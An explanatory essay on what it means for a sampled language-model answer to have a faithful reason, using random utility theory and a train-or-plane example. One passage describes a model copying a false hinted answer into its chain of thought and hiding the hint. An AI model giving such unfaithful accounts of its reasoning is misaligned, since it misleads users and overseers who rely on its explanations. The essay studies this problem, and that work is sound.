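# What it means for a stochastic policy to have a reason: faithful explanation of sampled outputs

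## What does it mean to explain an answer that was sampled?

A stochastic policy assigns a probability distribution over actions to each situation, then draws one action at random from it. The large language models behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini are stochastic policies, so the same model can answer the same question differently on different days. Users often want a reason along with the answer, and the reasons vary too. When a system follows a fixed rule, an explanation of its behaviour fairly clearly has to get that rule right. It is less clear what an explanation of a random draw has to get right. It could concern the sampled output, the probabilities it was drawn from, or some more settled preference that those probabilities express.

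Suppose a traveller asks a language model whether to go by train or plane, and the prompt includes a line with a cheap train fare. The model recommends the train with probability 0.7 and the plane with probability 0.3. Deleting only the fare line lowers the probability of the train to 0.4. (These figures are invented.) The traveller, who doesn't know these probabilities, runs the model once, and it recommends the train "because it is cheaper". Another run might have recommended the train for a different reason, or recommended the plane.

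### How a model produces an answer

A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one. At each step it computes a score, or logit, for every token in its vocabulary, and the softmax function turns these scores into probabilities. If $z_i$ is the logit of token $i$ and $T$ is a positive number, the temperature, then the probability of token $i$ is

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

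The exponential makes every term positive, and dividing by the sum makes the probabilities add up to one. A random draw picks a token, the software appends it to the text, and the model computes new scores from everything written so far. The finished answer from one such series of draws is a sample. By the time the model reaches "because", the word "train" is already part of its input, and the stated reason comes from further draws that depend on that word. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026), a position paper on models' explanations of their own outputs, cites an argument that the same process generates both the explanation and the prediction, and that this process has no access to information about how the prediction came about.

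Temperature sets how spread out the probabilities are. Suppose the recommendation is a single token, either "train" or "plane". Probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3 at a temperature of 1 mean that the logit for "train" is higher by about 0.85. A temperature of 0.5 doubles that gap, which raises the probability of "train" to 0.84, and a temperature of 2 halves it, which lowers the probability to 0.60. As the temperature approaches zero, the probability of "train" approaches one, and in the limit the model always takes the top-scoring token, which is called greedy decoding. A temperature of 1 leaves the model's learned distribution unmodified, as *Reliability Under Randomness* (2026) explains. Operators often cut off unlikely tokens as well. Top-k sampling keeps only the k most probable tokens, and nucleus (or top-p) sampling keeps the smallest set whose combined probability exceeds p. Any of these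 settings can change the 0.7, so strictly speaking the policy is the model together with its settings.

Setting the temperature to zero removes the variation, but it also replaces the policy that the traveller used with a different one. In the single-token version of the example, the greedy policy recommends the train with the fare line and the plane without it, so the fare looks decisive. If the train's probability had been 0.9 with the fare line and 0.6 without it, the greedy policy would have recommended the train both times. The fare would then have looked irrelevant, even though it changed the train's probability under the sampled policy by the same 30 percentage points.

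The mismatch can be worse when the model writes out its reasoning before its answer (a chain of thought). Suppose it opens by discussing speed with probability 0.3, price with 0.25, comfort with 0.25 and emissions with 0.2, and only the discussion of speed ends in "plane". Sampling gives the train seven times in ten. Greedy decoding takes the most probable opening, which is speed, and recommends the plane every time. Even a good explanation of the greedy answer would explain very little about the sampled answer the traveller received.

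There is also some evidence that current models work differently at low temperatures, in addition to varying less. Google's *Gemini 3 Developer Guide* advises developers to leave the temperature at 1.0, because lower values may cause looping or worse performance on complex mathematical and reasoning tasks. Developers can no longer change the temperature of several recent commercial models. According to Anthropic's *migration guide*, Claude Opus 4.7 and later Opus models reject any request that sets a non-default temperature, and Google's *Gemini 3.6 Flash* documentation says that the model ignores custom values.

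Even when developers could set the temperature to zero, this did not reliably produce identical answers. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, from Thinking Machines Lab, traced most of the leftover variation to batching. A server processes many users' requests together, and the size of the batch changes with the load. The batch size can change the order in which the hardware adds rounded numbers, which slightly changes the sums. In *Stochastic CHAOS*, Joshi, Aggarwal and colleagues (2026) give the example of a recipe that continues with "eggs" at probability 0.500 and "butter" at 0.499. A tiny numerical disturbance can reverse their order, and the whole text may diverge from that word onward. Thinking Machines Lab set out to eliminate the variation, while Joshi and colleagues argue that a language model implements a distribution and that collapsing it to one answer per prompt hides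 how the model behaves. The dispute matters less for the traveller's question than it might seem, since even a perfectly repeatable greedy answer would come from a different policy.

### Faithful, plausible and justifying reasons

An explanation is faithful if it correctly states what produced the output, and plausible if it convinces people. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) argues for strictly separating the two properties, which earlier work had often conflated. One of its examples is a program that learns to write explanations by imitating ones written by people. Such a program tends to produce text that people like, but its training doesn't guarantee that the text matches what the model did.

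They also use an invented case to show why they wanted human judgement kept out of tests of faithfulness. A system highlights the words that supposedly mattered to a model's answer. It highlights random content words when the answer is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. People who use the system do better at their task because they come to trust the answers with sensible-looking highlights, yet the highlights have no connection to the model's reasoning. Similarly, "Because it is cheaper" sounds right to the traveller because the train is cheaper, and she would find it just as convincing if the fare had played no part in the answer. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), a thesis, still draws this distinction between convincing and faithful explanations in much the same terms.

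Most definitions go on to require that the explanation name what causally mattered. The survey *Towards Transparent AI* (2025) asks that the stated rationale be causally linked to the prediction and contribute to it. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, break the requirement into four conditions, which they apply to a model's written reasoning:

- Causal relevance: the stated steps affect the conclusion. If someone can replace a step with its negation and still get the same answer, that step was irrelevant.
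- Causal dependence: the conclusion rests on the stated steps and not on some unstated factor.
- Completeness: the reasoning discloses all the critical causal factors, though it need not describe every internal computation.
- Soundness: the reasoning meets the appropriate standard of correctness, such as logic or the law.

Their example of causal dependence is a model that calculates the perimeter of a right triangle with sides of 5, 12 and 13 cm, which is 30 cm. If the prompt contains a false hint that the sum is 32, the model may copy 32 into its last step and give it as the answer without mentioning the hint. The written steps then look like a derivation, even though the hint determined the answer.

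Soundness fits badly with the other three conditions. Barez and colleagues say it is not a strict requirement, because a model can reason incorrectly, yet they count it among the conditions that are jointly necessary. An accurate report of bad reasoning would seem to be faithful. The trouble is that people use "reason" in two senses, for which philosophers have settled terms. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* distinguishes normative reasons, which favour or justify an action, from motivating reasons, in light of which the agent acts. A government may have a good reason to tax sugary drinks, because the tax will reduce child obesity, but introduce it because people in the government hold stock in a maker of low-sugar drinks. The health benefit is then a normative reason for the tax but not the government's motivating reason.

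The entry also separates motivating reasons from explanatory ones. Othello's motivating reason for killing Desdemona is her supposed infidelity. The infidelity never happened, so the explanatory reason is the fact that he believed it had. The causal definitions of faithfulness do not depend on whether anything in a language model corresponds to a motivating reason.

The traveller can easily check "because it is cheaper" as a justification by comparing the fares, and it doesn't matter that the recommendation came from a random draw. But as an explanation, it is a claim about the model, so comparing the fares is not enough to check it. *Benchmarking Faithfulness* (2023) quotes a definition by Camburu that also distinguishes a faithful explanation, which describes the model's decision process, from correct grounds for the answer.

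### Tests built for one answer per input

Jacovi and Goldberg also collected the three assumptions behind existing tests of faithfulness, but did not discuss sampling. Two of the assumptions refer to a model's predictions or decisions as if there were just one for each input. The third is that some parts of the input matter more to the model's reasoning than others, and that each part contributes independently. Tests based on it still check whether the model's decision changes. Assuming a single decision is fine for a program that labels film reviews as positive or negative and returns the same label each time, but it causes problems for the travel model.

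Under one assumption, two models make the same predictions if and only if they use the same reasoning process. Two identical copies of the travel model, each run once on the same prompt, give different recommendations in 42 percent of cases (2 × 0.7 × 0.3). Taken literally, the assumption implies that the copies use different reasoning processes in those cases, although they are the same model. Another assumption implies that a method of explanation is unfaithful if it gives different explanations for similar inputs and outputs. But two runs can both end in "train", one after a chain of thought about price and the other after one about comfort. If the draws really did lead the model to reason differently, different explanations of the two runs might both be right.

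Erasure tests have a related problem. The tester deletes the part of the input that supposedly mattered most and checks whether the decision changes. In the traveller example, after an answer of "train", a second run without the fare line would give "plane" with probability 0.6, which would seem to confirm that the fare mattered. But a second run with the fare line in place would still give "plane" with probability 0.3. A single rerun is therefore weak evidence, whether or not the answer changes.

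A natural repair is to replace the single prediction or decision with the probability distribution throughout. The two identical copies then agree, and the erasure test compares 0.7 with 0.4. The repair may well be right, but it assumes that the explanation is about the distribution rather than the traveller's own run.

Recent work has not settled on a way to handle this. *Investigating Training and Generalization in Faithful Self-Explanations of Large Language Models* (2025) defines the model's prediction as the most probable label, so each input has one answer. *From Plausible to Actionable* argues that evaluations of faithfulness should account for variation between runs and not treat the output of a single run as definitive.

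### What "because it is cheaper" could be true of

The traveller's sentence could be about this particular sample. It is then true if the fare helped to produce the "train" she received. In the simplest version, this means that the same run without the fare line would have ended in "plane". Most people would probably take the word "because" this way, and it fits the wording of Barez and colleagues, for whom an explanation is an account of why and how the model produced a particular output. A reason that is true in this way has sample-level faithfulness. But the model recommends the train four times in ten even without the fare, so her run may have been one that would have ended in "train" anyway. We can't tell whether it was from the two probabilities alone. We also need an assumption about how the outcome with the fare line is related to the outcome without it in a single run.

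The sentence could instead be about the distribution. It is then true if the fare helps shape the probabilities, and anyone who can run both prompts often enough can check this. *Words as Difference Makers* (2026), an analysis of how language models pick up causal structure from text, similarly holds that in random settings a circumstance makes a difference to a probability distribution. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) counts an explanation as faithful if it helps an observer predict how the model will behave on related inputs, and for a sampled policy the observer could be predicting a probability. But the fare shapes the probabilities in exactly the same way in the runs that end in "plane", where nobody would offer it as the reason for the answer.

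Or the sentence could be about the preferences behind the probabilities. It would then be true if the policy prefers cheaper travel and the fare line affects the choice through that preference. The drop from 0.7 to 0.4 does not establish this, because the fare line also adds a mention of the train, and any extra mention might raise the probability of "train", whatever the price. A preference for low cost should also show up in other choices, such as when the plane has the cheap fare or a still cheaper coach joins the options. Preference-level faithfulness also presupposes that the random choices express preferences. Random utility theory in economics gives exact conditions for this, treating choice probabilities as the result of one fixed probability distribution over preference orderings, and a policy's choice probabilities can fail to meet them.

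## When can random choices be read as coming from preferences?

The travel model's choices would express preferences in a fairly literal sense if each run amounted to drawing a ranking of the options at random and recommending the top one. We can tell from the model's choice probabilities whether its choices could have arisen this way, without looking inside it.

The analysis starts with a stochastic choice function, which gives the probability $\rho(x, A)$ of choosing option $x$ from each menu $A$. If the options are the train ($x$), the plane ($y$) and the coach ($z$), the function covers three menus of two options and one menu of three. The rest of the prompt stays the same across menus. A train with a cheap fare counts as a different option from the same train with no fare stated, because the fare may change where the train ranks.

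A random utility model explains the whole table with a single probability distribution $\mu$ over strict orderings of the options, meaning orderings without ties:

$$\rho(x, A) = \mu(\text{orderings that rank } x \text{ above everything else in } A)$$

The name comes from an equivalent description in which each option gets a random number, called its utility, and the option with the highest utility is chosen. Only the order of the utilities affects the choice, so we can work with orderings alone.

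The distribution $\mu$ has to be the same for every menu. If it could vary with the menu, the model would fit any behaviour, and the traveller could learn nothing from it about what the policy prefers. For each option $x$ in a menu $A$, we could give probability $\rho(x, A)$ to some ordering that starts with $x$. For example, suppose a policy always recommends the train when the alternatives are train and plane, but always recommends the plane when the coach is added. We could fit this by putting all the probability on an ordering with the train first for the first menu, and on an ordering with the plane first for the second.

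### From handwriting to bus routes

The idea began in psychology with Louis Thurstone's 1927 paper *A Law of Comparative Judgment*. An observer who compares the same two specimens of handwriting on several occasions does not always pick the same one as better. To explain this, Thurstone supposed that each specimen produces a response in the observer that fluctuates from one occasion to the next, and that the observer picks the specimen with the higher response. In his simplest case, the responses to all specimens fluctuate equally and independently. If the observer then picks the first specimen 60 percent of the time, the typical responses to the two specimens are 0.36 standard deviations apart. Thurstone called the resulting scale "at best an artificial construct" and did not think he had discovered a quantity in the observer's head.

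He also noticed that the same equation could describe a group of judges who each compare the specimens once, although he thought this needed an extra assumption. Economists later relied heavily on this group interpretation. In 1959 the psychologist Duncan Luce proposed a formula for choice probabilities that is still the most widely used. Block and Marschak (1959), in *Random Orderings and Stochastic Theories of Response*, published the following year, studied random orderings and the inequalities now named after them. In the 1970s Daniel McFadden turned random utility into a practical forecasting method, which could predict, for example, how many commuters would take a new train line. The randomness mostly represented differences between commuters that the analyst could not see.

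### The three-option case

The simplest consequence of the model is regularity, which means that adding an option to a menu never raises the probability of choosing an option already there. An ordering that ranks $x$ above everything else in a menu also ranks $x$ above everything else in any subset that contains $x$. So every ordering that picks $x$ from the larger menu also picks it from the smaller one, and the probability of choosing $x$ from the larger menu cannot be greater.

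With three options, the same reasoning recovers the probability of every ordering. Suppose the policy chooses the train over the plane, the train over the coach and the plane over the coach with probability 0.6 each, and that it chooses the train, plane and coach with probabilities 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3 when all three are available. Adding the coach to the choice between train and plane lowers the train's probability from 0.6 to 0.4. This drop of 0.2 is the total probability of the orderings in which the train beats the plane but loses to the coach. The only such ordering is coach, train, plane ($zxy$), so its probability must be 0.2. Similar subtractions give the probabilities of the other five orderings.

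| Ordering | Choice probability that falls when the third option joins | Plane's share of full menu 0.3 | Plane's share of full menu 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $xyz$ | $y$ against $z$ | 0.6 − 0.3 = 0.3 | 0.6 − 0.5 = 0.1 |
| $xzy$ | $z$ against $y$ | 0.4 − 0.3 = 0.1 | 0.4 − 0.2 = 0.2 |
| $yxz$ | $x$ against $z$ | 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2 | 0.6 − 0.3 = 0.3 |
| $yzx$ | $z$ against $x$ | 0.4 − 0.3 = 0.1 | 0.4 − 0.2 = 0.2 |
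| $zxy$ | $x$ against $y$ | 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2 | 0.6 − 0.3 = 0.3 |
| $zyx$ | $y$ against $x$ | 0.4 − 0.3 = 0.1 | 0.4 − 0.5 = −0.1 |

The numbers in the third column are nonnegative and add up to one, so they form a probability distribution, and this distribution reproduces every figure in the example. For instance, the train ranks above the plane in $xyz$, $xzy$ and $zxy$, which have a total probability of 0.3 + 0.1 + 0.2 = 0.6.

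In the last column, the plane's share of the full menu rises to 0.5, with 0.3 left for the train and 0.2 for the coach, while the choices between pairs stay the same. The numbers still add up to one, but the ordering $zyx$ would need a probability of −0.1. No other distribution over orderings fits, because the subtraction fixes each probability. The plane is now chosen more often from the full menu (0.5) than when the train is the only alternative (0.4), which violates regularity. Someone who looked only at choices between pairs could not detect this, because the two versions of the policy agree on all of them.

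### The decoy effect

People sometimes produce this kind of violation. *Deviations of rational choice* describes an experiment by Simonson and Tversky in which one group chose between six dollars and a nice pen, and 36 percent took the pen. A second group could also choose a plain, less attractive pen. Only 2 percent chose it, but the share taking the nice pen rose to 46 percent. To fit both results, a random utility model would have to give the ordering that puts the plain pen first, the nice pen second and the money last a probability of 0.36 − 0.46 = −0.10, which is impossible.

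The plain pen is a decoy, an option clearly worse than one of the others but not clearly worse than the rest. According to *The attraction effect in perceptual decision-making*, Luce had remarked that regularity was the one axiom of rational choice that no data had yet violated, and Huber, Payne and Puto then found a violation in the first study of decoys. *The Effect of Expected Value on Attraction Effect Preference Reversals* describes later reports of the effect in choices between gambles, in simple perceptual judgements, in animals and even in slime mould, but it also cites more recent work that casts doubt on how robust the effect is in consumer choices.

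The average effect of a decoy can be small and hide considerable variation between people. In an experiment in *Attraction to similar options*, 38 people chose the option the decoy was meant to help 52 percent of the time on average, where 50 percent would mean no effect. Individual rates ranged from 38 to 68 percent. Only seven people differed significantly from 50 percent, and some of them chose the option less than half the time. This measure compares the target with its competitor when the decoy is already present, so it does not directly test regularity. But the results suggest that decoys influence choices less dependably than the pen experiment alone would imply.

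It is also unclear how a decoy affects the person choosing. The model in *Deviations of rational choice* can reproduce the pen results either by having the plain pen count against the money or by having the two pens support each other. A shopper who doesn't know much about pens may also learn from comparing them that the nice one is well made. In that case, her belief about this pen changed but her taste for well-made pens didn't. The random utility model still fails, because the menu changed the ordering.

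### Four or more options

When there are three options and the table covers every menu, some distribution over orderings can produce the table if and only if it satisfies regularity. With four options, a table can satisfy regularity everywhere and still not be produced by any distribution over orderings.

Take a fourth option $w$, say a lift with a friend. Suppose the policy chooses the train with probability 0.5 when the only alternative is the plane, 0.4 when the coach is added, 0.4 when the lift is added instead, and 0.2 when both are added. Each addition lowers the train's probability, which is consistent with regularity, and the rest of the table can be filled in without violating it. Adding the coach lowers the train's probability by 0.1 when the lift is not on the menu and by 0.2 when it is. In a random utility model, the second drop cannot be larger than the first. The second drop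 is the total probability of the orderings in which the train beats the plane and the lift but loses to the coach. These are all among the orderings in which the train beats the plane but loses to the coach, which have a total probability of only 0.1.

The Block–Marschak inequalities extend this reasoning to menus of any size. For every menu $D$ and every option $x$ in it, they require

$$\sum_{E \supseteq D} (-1)^{|E \setminus D|}\, \rho(x, E) \geq 0$$

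The sum runs over $D$ and every larger menu containing it, with a plus sign when $E$ has an even number of extra options and a minus sign when it has an odd number. If only one option is missing from $D$, the inequality is an instance of regularity. If two are missing, it is the comparison of losses just described, which here comes to 0.5 − 0.4 − 0.4 + 0.2 = −0.1. *Axiomatization of random utility models with missing data* (2023) sets out the general case. For a random utility model, the sum equals the probability of the orderings that rank every option outside $D$ above $x$, and $x$ above everything else in $D$. Since probabilities can't be negative, any such model must satisfy all the inequalities. Jean-Claude Falmagne proved in 1978 that if a complete table satisfies them all, some distribution over orderings reproduces it.

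It is harder to say what behaviour the inequalities describe. Regularity has a plain meaning, and the rule about losses can be given one with some effort. Beyond these two, the alternating sums don't obviously express principles of sensible choice, and *Measuring Stochastic Rationality* (2023) calls their behavioural interpretation "far from transparent".

### Cyclic choices from consistent orderings

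Transitivity is a more familiar test of coherent preferences. Anyone who prefers $x$ to $y$ and $y$ to $z$ should also prefer $x$ to $z$. For random choices, the obvious translation is that someone prefers $x$ to $y$ if they choose $x$ over $y$ at least half the time. Transitivity then becomes weak stochastic transitivity, which requires that if $x$ is chosen over $y$ at least half the time, and $y$ over $z$ at least half the time, then $x$ is chosen over $z$ at least half the time. Amos Tversky used this condition in a well-known 1969 experiment. Each participant saw all ten pairs from a set of five gambles, each pair twenty times, and the results seemed to show that some people had intransitive preferences.

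Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober argue in *Transitivity of Preferences* that this was the wrong translation. In their example, a student meets his advisor three times a week and offers her a choice of two meeting places each time. Over many meetings, she chooses the alumni centre ($x$) over the library ($y$), the library over the coffee shop ($z$), and the coffee shop over the alumni centre, each two thirds of the time, which makes her preferences look cyclic. She always picks the place nearer to where she has just taught, and she teaches in a different building on Mondays, Wednesdays and Fridays. Her orderings on the three days are $xyz$, $yzx$ and $zxy$. Each ordering is transitive, but an equal mixture of them produces a cycle of two-thirds majorities, because $x$ beats $y$ in the first and third, $y$ beats $z$ in the first and second, and $z$ beats $x$ in the second and third.

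A second advisor in the same example looks much more sensible. She chooses the alumni centre over the library 90 percent of the time, the library over the coffee shop 90 percent of the time, and the alumni centre over the coffee shop 70 percent of the time. Her majorities are transitive, yet no mixture of orderings can produce these figures. If she ranks the alumni centre below the library in at most 10 percent of cases, and the library below the coffee shop in at most 10 percent, then she can rank the alumni centre below the coffee shop in at most 20 percent, and she chose the coffee shop in 30. The condition she violates is called a triangle inequality:

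$$\rho(x, \{x,y\}) + \rho(y, \{y,z\}) - \rho(x, \{x,z\}) \leq 1$$

Choice probabilities can satisfy weak stochastic transitivity without fitting a random utility model, and can fit a random utility model without satisfying weak stochastic transitivity. *Is Complexity the Problem?* (2026) makes a similar point about simple scalability, a family of models in which choice probabilities depend on a single scale value for each option. Some random utility models are outside this family, and some models in the family are not random utility models.

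Regenwetter and his colleagues applied the triangle inequalities to Tversky's data and to data from more than twenty other studies, and found violations about as often as chance would produce them. This undermines the claim that the participants had intransitive preferences, but it does not establish that each participant had a mixture of transitive orderings, because something else could have produced data consistent with a mixture.

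The second advisor's figures also show why the Block–Marschak inequalities aren't enough in practice. They need choice probabilities from larger menus, and her student only ever offered pairs. McFadden and Marcel Richter found a condition that works for whatever menus happen to be in the data, the Axiom of Revealed Stochastic Preference. Stoye (2019), in *Revealed Stochastic Preference*, states it in terms of trials. A trial picks one of the observed menus and some of the options on it, and it succeeds if the choice from that menu is one of those options. The axiom says that for any finite list of trials, with repeats allowed,

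$$\sum_{m} \Pr(\text{trial } m \text{ succeeds}) \;\leq\; \max_{\text{orderings}} \,(\text{number of trials that succeed under that ordering})$$

For the second advisor, let the three trials be choosing the alumni centre from the first pair, the library from the second and the coffee shop from the third. An ordering can make at most two of these succeed, because all three together would form a cycle, so the right-hand side is 2. Her probabilities add up to 0.9 + 0.9 + 0.3 = 2.1, which violates the axiom. The first advisor's add up to exactly 2, the most the axiom allows.

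Every random utility model satisfies the axiom because the left-hand side is then an average, over the orderings, of the number of trials that succeed, and an average can't exceed the maximum. The proof of the converse is geometric. Every ordering gives one fully predictable pattern of choices, and the mixtures of these patterns fill a many-sided solid with the patterns at its corners. If a table of choice probabilities lies outside the solid, a flat surface separates the two, so some weighted sum of the probabilities is higher for the table than for any corner. Stoye's short proof turns this weighted sum into a list of trials that violates the axiom. It first adds the same large enough constant to every weight, which makes them all positive and raises both sides equally, since the probabilities in each menu sum to one. It then adjusts the weights slightly to make them fractions and multiplies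 them up to whole numbers, so that a weight of three means repeating a trial three times.

For choices between pairs, the triangle inequalities are all the axiom requires when there are at most five options. With more options, working out the full list of requirements is usually infeasible. The number of orderings also grows fast, from 24 with four options to more than $10^{25}$ with twenty-five. Chang, Saito and Zhu (2026), in *Alternative Computational Formulations for Testing Discrete-Choice Random Utility Models*, note that the testing problem is NP-hard, so no known method is fast in every case. Their method, which measures the distance from the observed probabilities to the nearest point of the solid, cut the time for one test on 25 options from 57 hours to about 25 minutes.

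### Luce's rule and the two buses

Luce's formula is a much more restrictive model than random utility in general. Each option has one positive score $v$, and its probability is its share of the total score on the menu:

$$\rho(x, A) = \frac{v(x)}{\sum_{y \in A} v(y)}$$

The softmax function has the same form, with $v = e^{z/T}$ for a logit $z$. (A language model computes new logits when the menu in its prompt changes, so the formula alone does not make its choices follow Luce's rule from one menu to another.)

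Under Luce's rule, the odds between two options are $v(x)/v(y)$ whatever else is on the menu. This property is called the independence of irrelevant alternatives, or IIA. Conversely, if all the probabilities are positive, IIA implies Luce's rule, because each option's probability on the full menu can serve as its score on every smaller menu. IIA also implies regularity, because a new option has to shrink all the existing probabilities in the same proportion. The original travel figures show that regularity does not imply IIA. A distribution over orderings reproduces every figure, so regularity holds, but adding the coach changes the odds of train to plane from 1.5 (0.6 to 0.4) to about 1.33 (0.4 to 0.3), which violates IIA.

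Every case of Luce's rule is a random utility model. One way to build the orderings is to draw the top option by Luce's rule, then the second from those that remain, and so on. If $x$, $y$ and $z$ have scores of 2, 1 and 1, $x$ comes first with probability 1/2. It also beats $y$ when $z$ comes first and $x$ second, which has probability 1/4 × 2/3 = 1/6. The total probability that $x$ beats $y$ is therefore 2/3, the same as Luce's rule gives when $x$ and $y$ are the only options.

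The standard objection to Luce's rule is an example with two buses. A commuter is equally likely to drive or take the blue bus. The bus company then adds a red bus, identical except for its colour. Luce's rule keeps the odds between the car and the blue bus even. If the commuter doesn't care about colour, the odds between the buses are also even, so each option has a probability of one third. Adding the red bus would therefore cut the probability of driving from a half to a third. It is far more plausible that the probability of driving stays at a half and each bus gets a quarter.

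A random utility model can produce the plausible answer by giving probability 1/4 to each of the two orderings that put the car first and each of the two that put it last. The car is then chosen half the time, whether it is offered with one bus or both. Luce's rule goes wrong because it treats the appeal of each bus as varying independently, when a day that is good for one bus is also good for the other.

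The same trouble affects all independent-noise models, in which each option has a fixed score plus its own independent noise from a common distribution. Three options with equal scores must each be chosen a third of the time by symmetry, whatever the shape of the noise. These models also can't produce the first advisor's cycle, because the option with the higher score is always chosen more often in a pair. Some machine-learning papers use "random utility model" to mean only this narrower class. If a policy fails an IIA test or its majorities run in a cycle, that counts against independent noise, but its choices could still come from a mixture of orderings.

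### What passing and failing say about a stable preference

A policy that passes all these tests behaves as if it drew an ordering from a fixed distribution, but it need not have any real preferences. For example, a travel model that ignores how the options differ and picks one uniformly at random obeys Luce's rule with equal scores, and therefore satisfies IIA, regularity and all the Block–Marschak inequalities. If it told the traveller that it had recommended the train because it prefers cheaper travel, the statement would be false.

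The test can also be too easy to pass. In the original travel example, the probability of choosing the train was 0.7 with the cheap fare and 0.4 without it, but any two probabilities would have passed. These two fit a probability of 0.4 for ranking both versions of the train above the plane, 0.3 for ranking only the cheap train above it, and 0.3 for ranking both below it. A serious test needs overlapping menus, and more options may help. When Chang and colleagues reanalysed a 25-option dataset on choice overload, the evidence against random utility tended to be stronger in the full data than in random subsets with about half the options.

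The orderings may belong to different people or to a single decision maker. *Measuring Stochastic Rationality* points out that in the usual economic reading, each person has a fixed utility function and the randomness comes from which person is picked. This may be why many economists regard the model as rational. The paper argues that the same model, applied to a single decision maker, may be flexible enough to cover choices that are less than fully rational. On the economic reading, each run of a language model would resemble a different person drawn from a population. An explanation could then cite the preference at work in one run, but that preference might be absent from the next.

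The first advisor's case is more encouraging, because her orderings vary while her reason does not. On any day she can truthfully say that she chose the coffee shop, or the library, because it was closer. Distance and the timetable together explain both her individual choices and their frequencies. If she had instead drawn one of the three orderings from a hat each morning, the best reason she could give would be the ordering she happened to draw. The choice probabilities would be exactly the same, so no test based on them can distinguish the two advisors. To find out which of them a policy resembles, someone would have to compare its choices across circumstances, as the student could by noting the day of the week, or examine how the policy works inside. With four or more options, the choice probabilities may not even determine a unique distribution over orderings.

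Failing the test is more informative than passing it, at least if there are enough samples to rule out chance. Chang and colleagues observe that a rejection of random utility can be evidence that preferences alone do not explain the choices, and two current language models failed their test. If the recommendations to the traveller failed, no fixed mixture of rankings could have produced them, so a reason that cites only such rankings would leave something out. In the pen experiment, "because I like it better than six dollars" would be incomplete for at least some of the people who took the nice pen. Fewer people would have taken it if the plain pen had not been there, so a faithful reason for those choices would have to mention the plain pen.

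One could try to keep the preference interpretation by redescribing the options, so that a nice pen offered next to a plain one counts as a different option from a nice pen offered alone. This is sometimes reasonable, as when the plain pen carries information about the nice one. But if any redescription is allowed, the distribution can again vary with the menu, and no choices could contradict the theory.

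Some preferences can be stable even when the choices as a whole don't fit the model. Only 2 percent of the second group took the plain pen, so the preference for the nice pen over the plain one looks steady enough to cite, even though the full results violate regularity. The size of a violation also matters. In the altered travel example, moving a tenth of the full-menu recommendations from the plane to the other options would bring the policy back within the model, so preferences could still account for most of what it recommends.

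## Can the preferences behind random choices be recovered?

If the travel model passes every test for random utility, at least one distribution over orderings reproduces its choice probabilities. Several quite different distributions might reproduce them equally well, and a reason that cites the model's preferences could be true under one and false under another. Economists call a hidden quantity identified if unlimited choice data would determine it uniquely. The distribution over orderings is identified with three options, as the earlier subtractions showed, but usually not with four.

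### Fishburn's example

Peter Fishburn published the standard example in 1998. On one account of the travel model, each run draws one of two orderings with equal probability: train, plane, coach, lift ($xyzw$) or plane, train, lift, coach ($yxwz$). On a second account, the two equally likely orderings are train, plane, lift, coach ($xywz$) and plane, train, coach, lift ($yxzw$). The table lists the highest-ranked option in each of five menus under each ordering.

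| Menu | $xyzw$ (first account) | $yxwz$ (first account) | $xywz$ (second account) | $yxzw$ (second account) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| all four options | train | plane | train | plane |
| train, plane | train | plane | train | plane |
| train, coach, lift | train | train | train | train |
| plane, coach | plane | plane | plane | plane |
| coach, lift | coach | lift | lift | coach |

The two accounts give the same choice probabilities in every row, and they also agree on the six other menus. If a menu contains both the train and the plane, both accounts give each option a probability of one half. If it contains only one of the two, that option ranks highest on that menu in all four orderings, so it is always chosen.

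Suppose a run recommends the train from the full menu and adds that it prefers public transport, and so would also rank the coach above a lift from a friend. The remark about the coach is true on the first account, where every run that picks the train has drawn $xyzw$, but false on the second, where every such run has drawn $xywz$. We can't tell which account is right from a record of how often the policy chooses each option from each menu, however long the record is.

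Some reasons avoid this problem. "I rank the train above the plane" is true of every run that picks the train from the full menu, on either account. But people usually give more general reasons, such as a preference for public transport or for low emissions. Those reasons also affect how the rejected options rank against each other, and the choice probabilities may not determine those rankings.

The choice data don't show which preferences occur together. On both accounts, the policy prefers the train to the plane half the time and the coach to the lift half the time, but these two preferences always occur together on the first account and never on the second. Caradonna and Turansick (2026), in *Identification in Stochastic Choice*, prove that every failure of identification in the random utility model comes from exchanges of this kind. An exchange swaps the lower parts of two orderings that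 have the same set of options in the top places. An even mixture of the new pair gives the same choice probabilities as an even mixture of the old pair. Any two distributions over orderings that give the same choice probabilities on every menu differ by a finite series of such exchanges. One of the paper's examples, with six options, needs two exchanges in succession.

Their result also shows how much remains uncertain in a given case. In another of their examples, four groups of voters hold the four orderings in the table, with shares of 1/4, 1/4, 3/8 and 1/8 from left to right. We can move equal amounts of probability from the last two orderings to the first two until the fourth reaches zero, or from the first two to the last two until the first two reach zero. The third group's share could therefore be anything from 1/4 to 5/8.

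For the travel model, these shares mean that it picks the train from the full menu in 5/8 of its runs. It could rank the coach above the lift in anywhere from none to 3/5 of those runs. We therefore can't say exactly how often the remark about the coach would be true, but it would be false in at least 2/5 of the runs that recommend the train.

### What the choice probabilities fix

Falmagne showed that every account must give the same values for the Block–Marschak sums. Each sum is the probability that a particular set of options ranks above $x$ and all the others rank below it. Adding the sums for all sets of the same size gives the probability that $x$ comes in a given place. In Fishburn's example, the coach comes third in half the runs and last in the other half, whichever account is right.

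*Identification in the Random Utility Model* (Turansick, 2021) establishes exactly when these probabilities are consistent with only one distribution over orderings. Each ordering corresponds to a path that starts with the full set of options and removes them one at a time, highest-ranked first. The Block–Marschak sums give the total probability flowing along each step. In Fishburn's example, two streams reach the point where only the coach and the lift remain, one from orderings that rank the train first and the other from orderings that rank the plane first. Two streams also leave that point, one for orderings that rank the coach next and the other for those that rank the lift next. The choice probabilities don't determine how the incoming streams connect to the outgoing ones.

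The distribution is unique if and only if no two of its orderings rank the same group of options at the top but order both that group and the remaining options differently. Some varied mixtures satisfy this condition. The professor who always chose the nearest meeting place had the orderings $xyz$, $yzx$ and $zxy$. With a fourth place and a fourth teaching day, she might have $xyzw$, $yzwx$, $zwxy$ and $wxyz$. No two of these share a top group of one, two or three options, so choice data would determine her distribution exactly.

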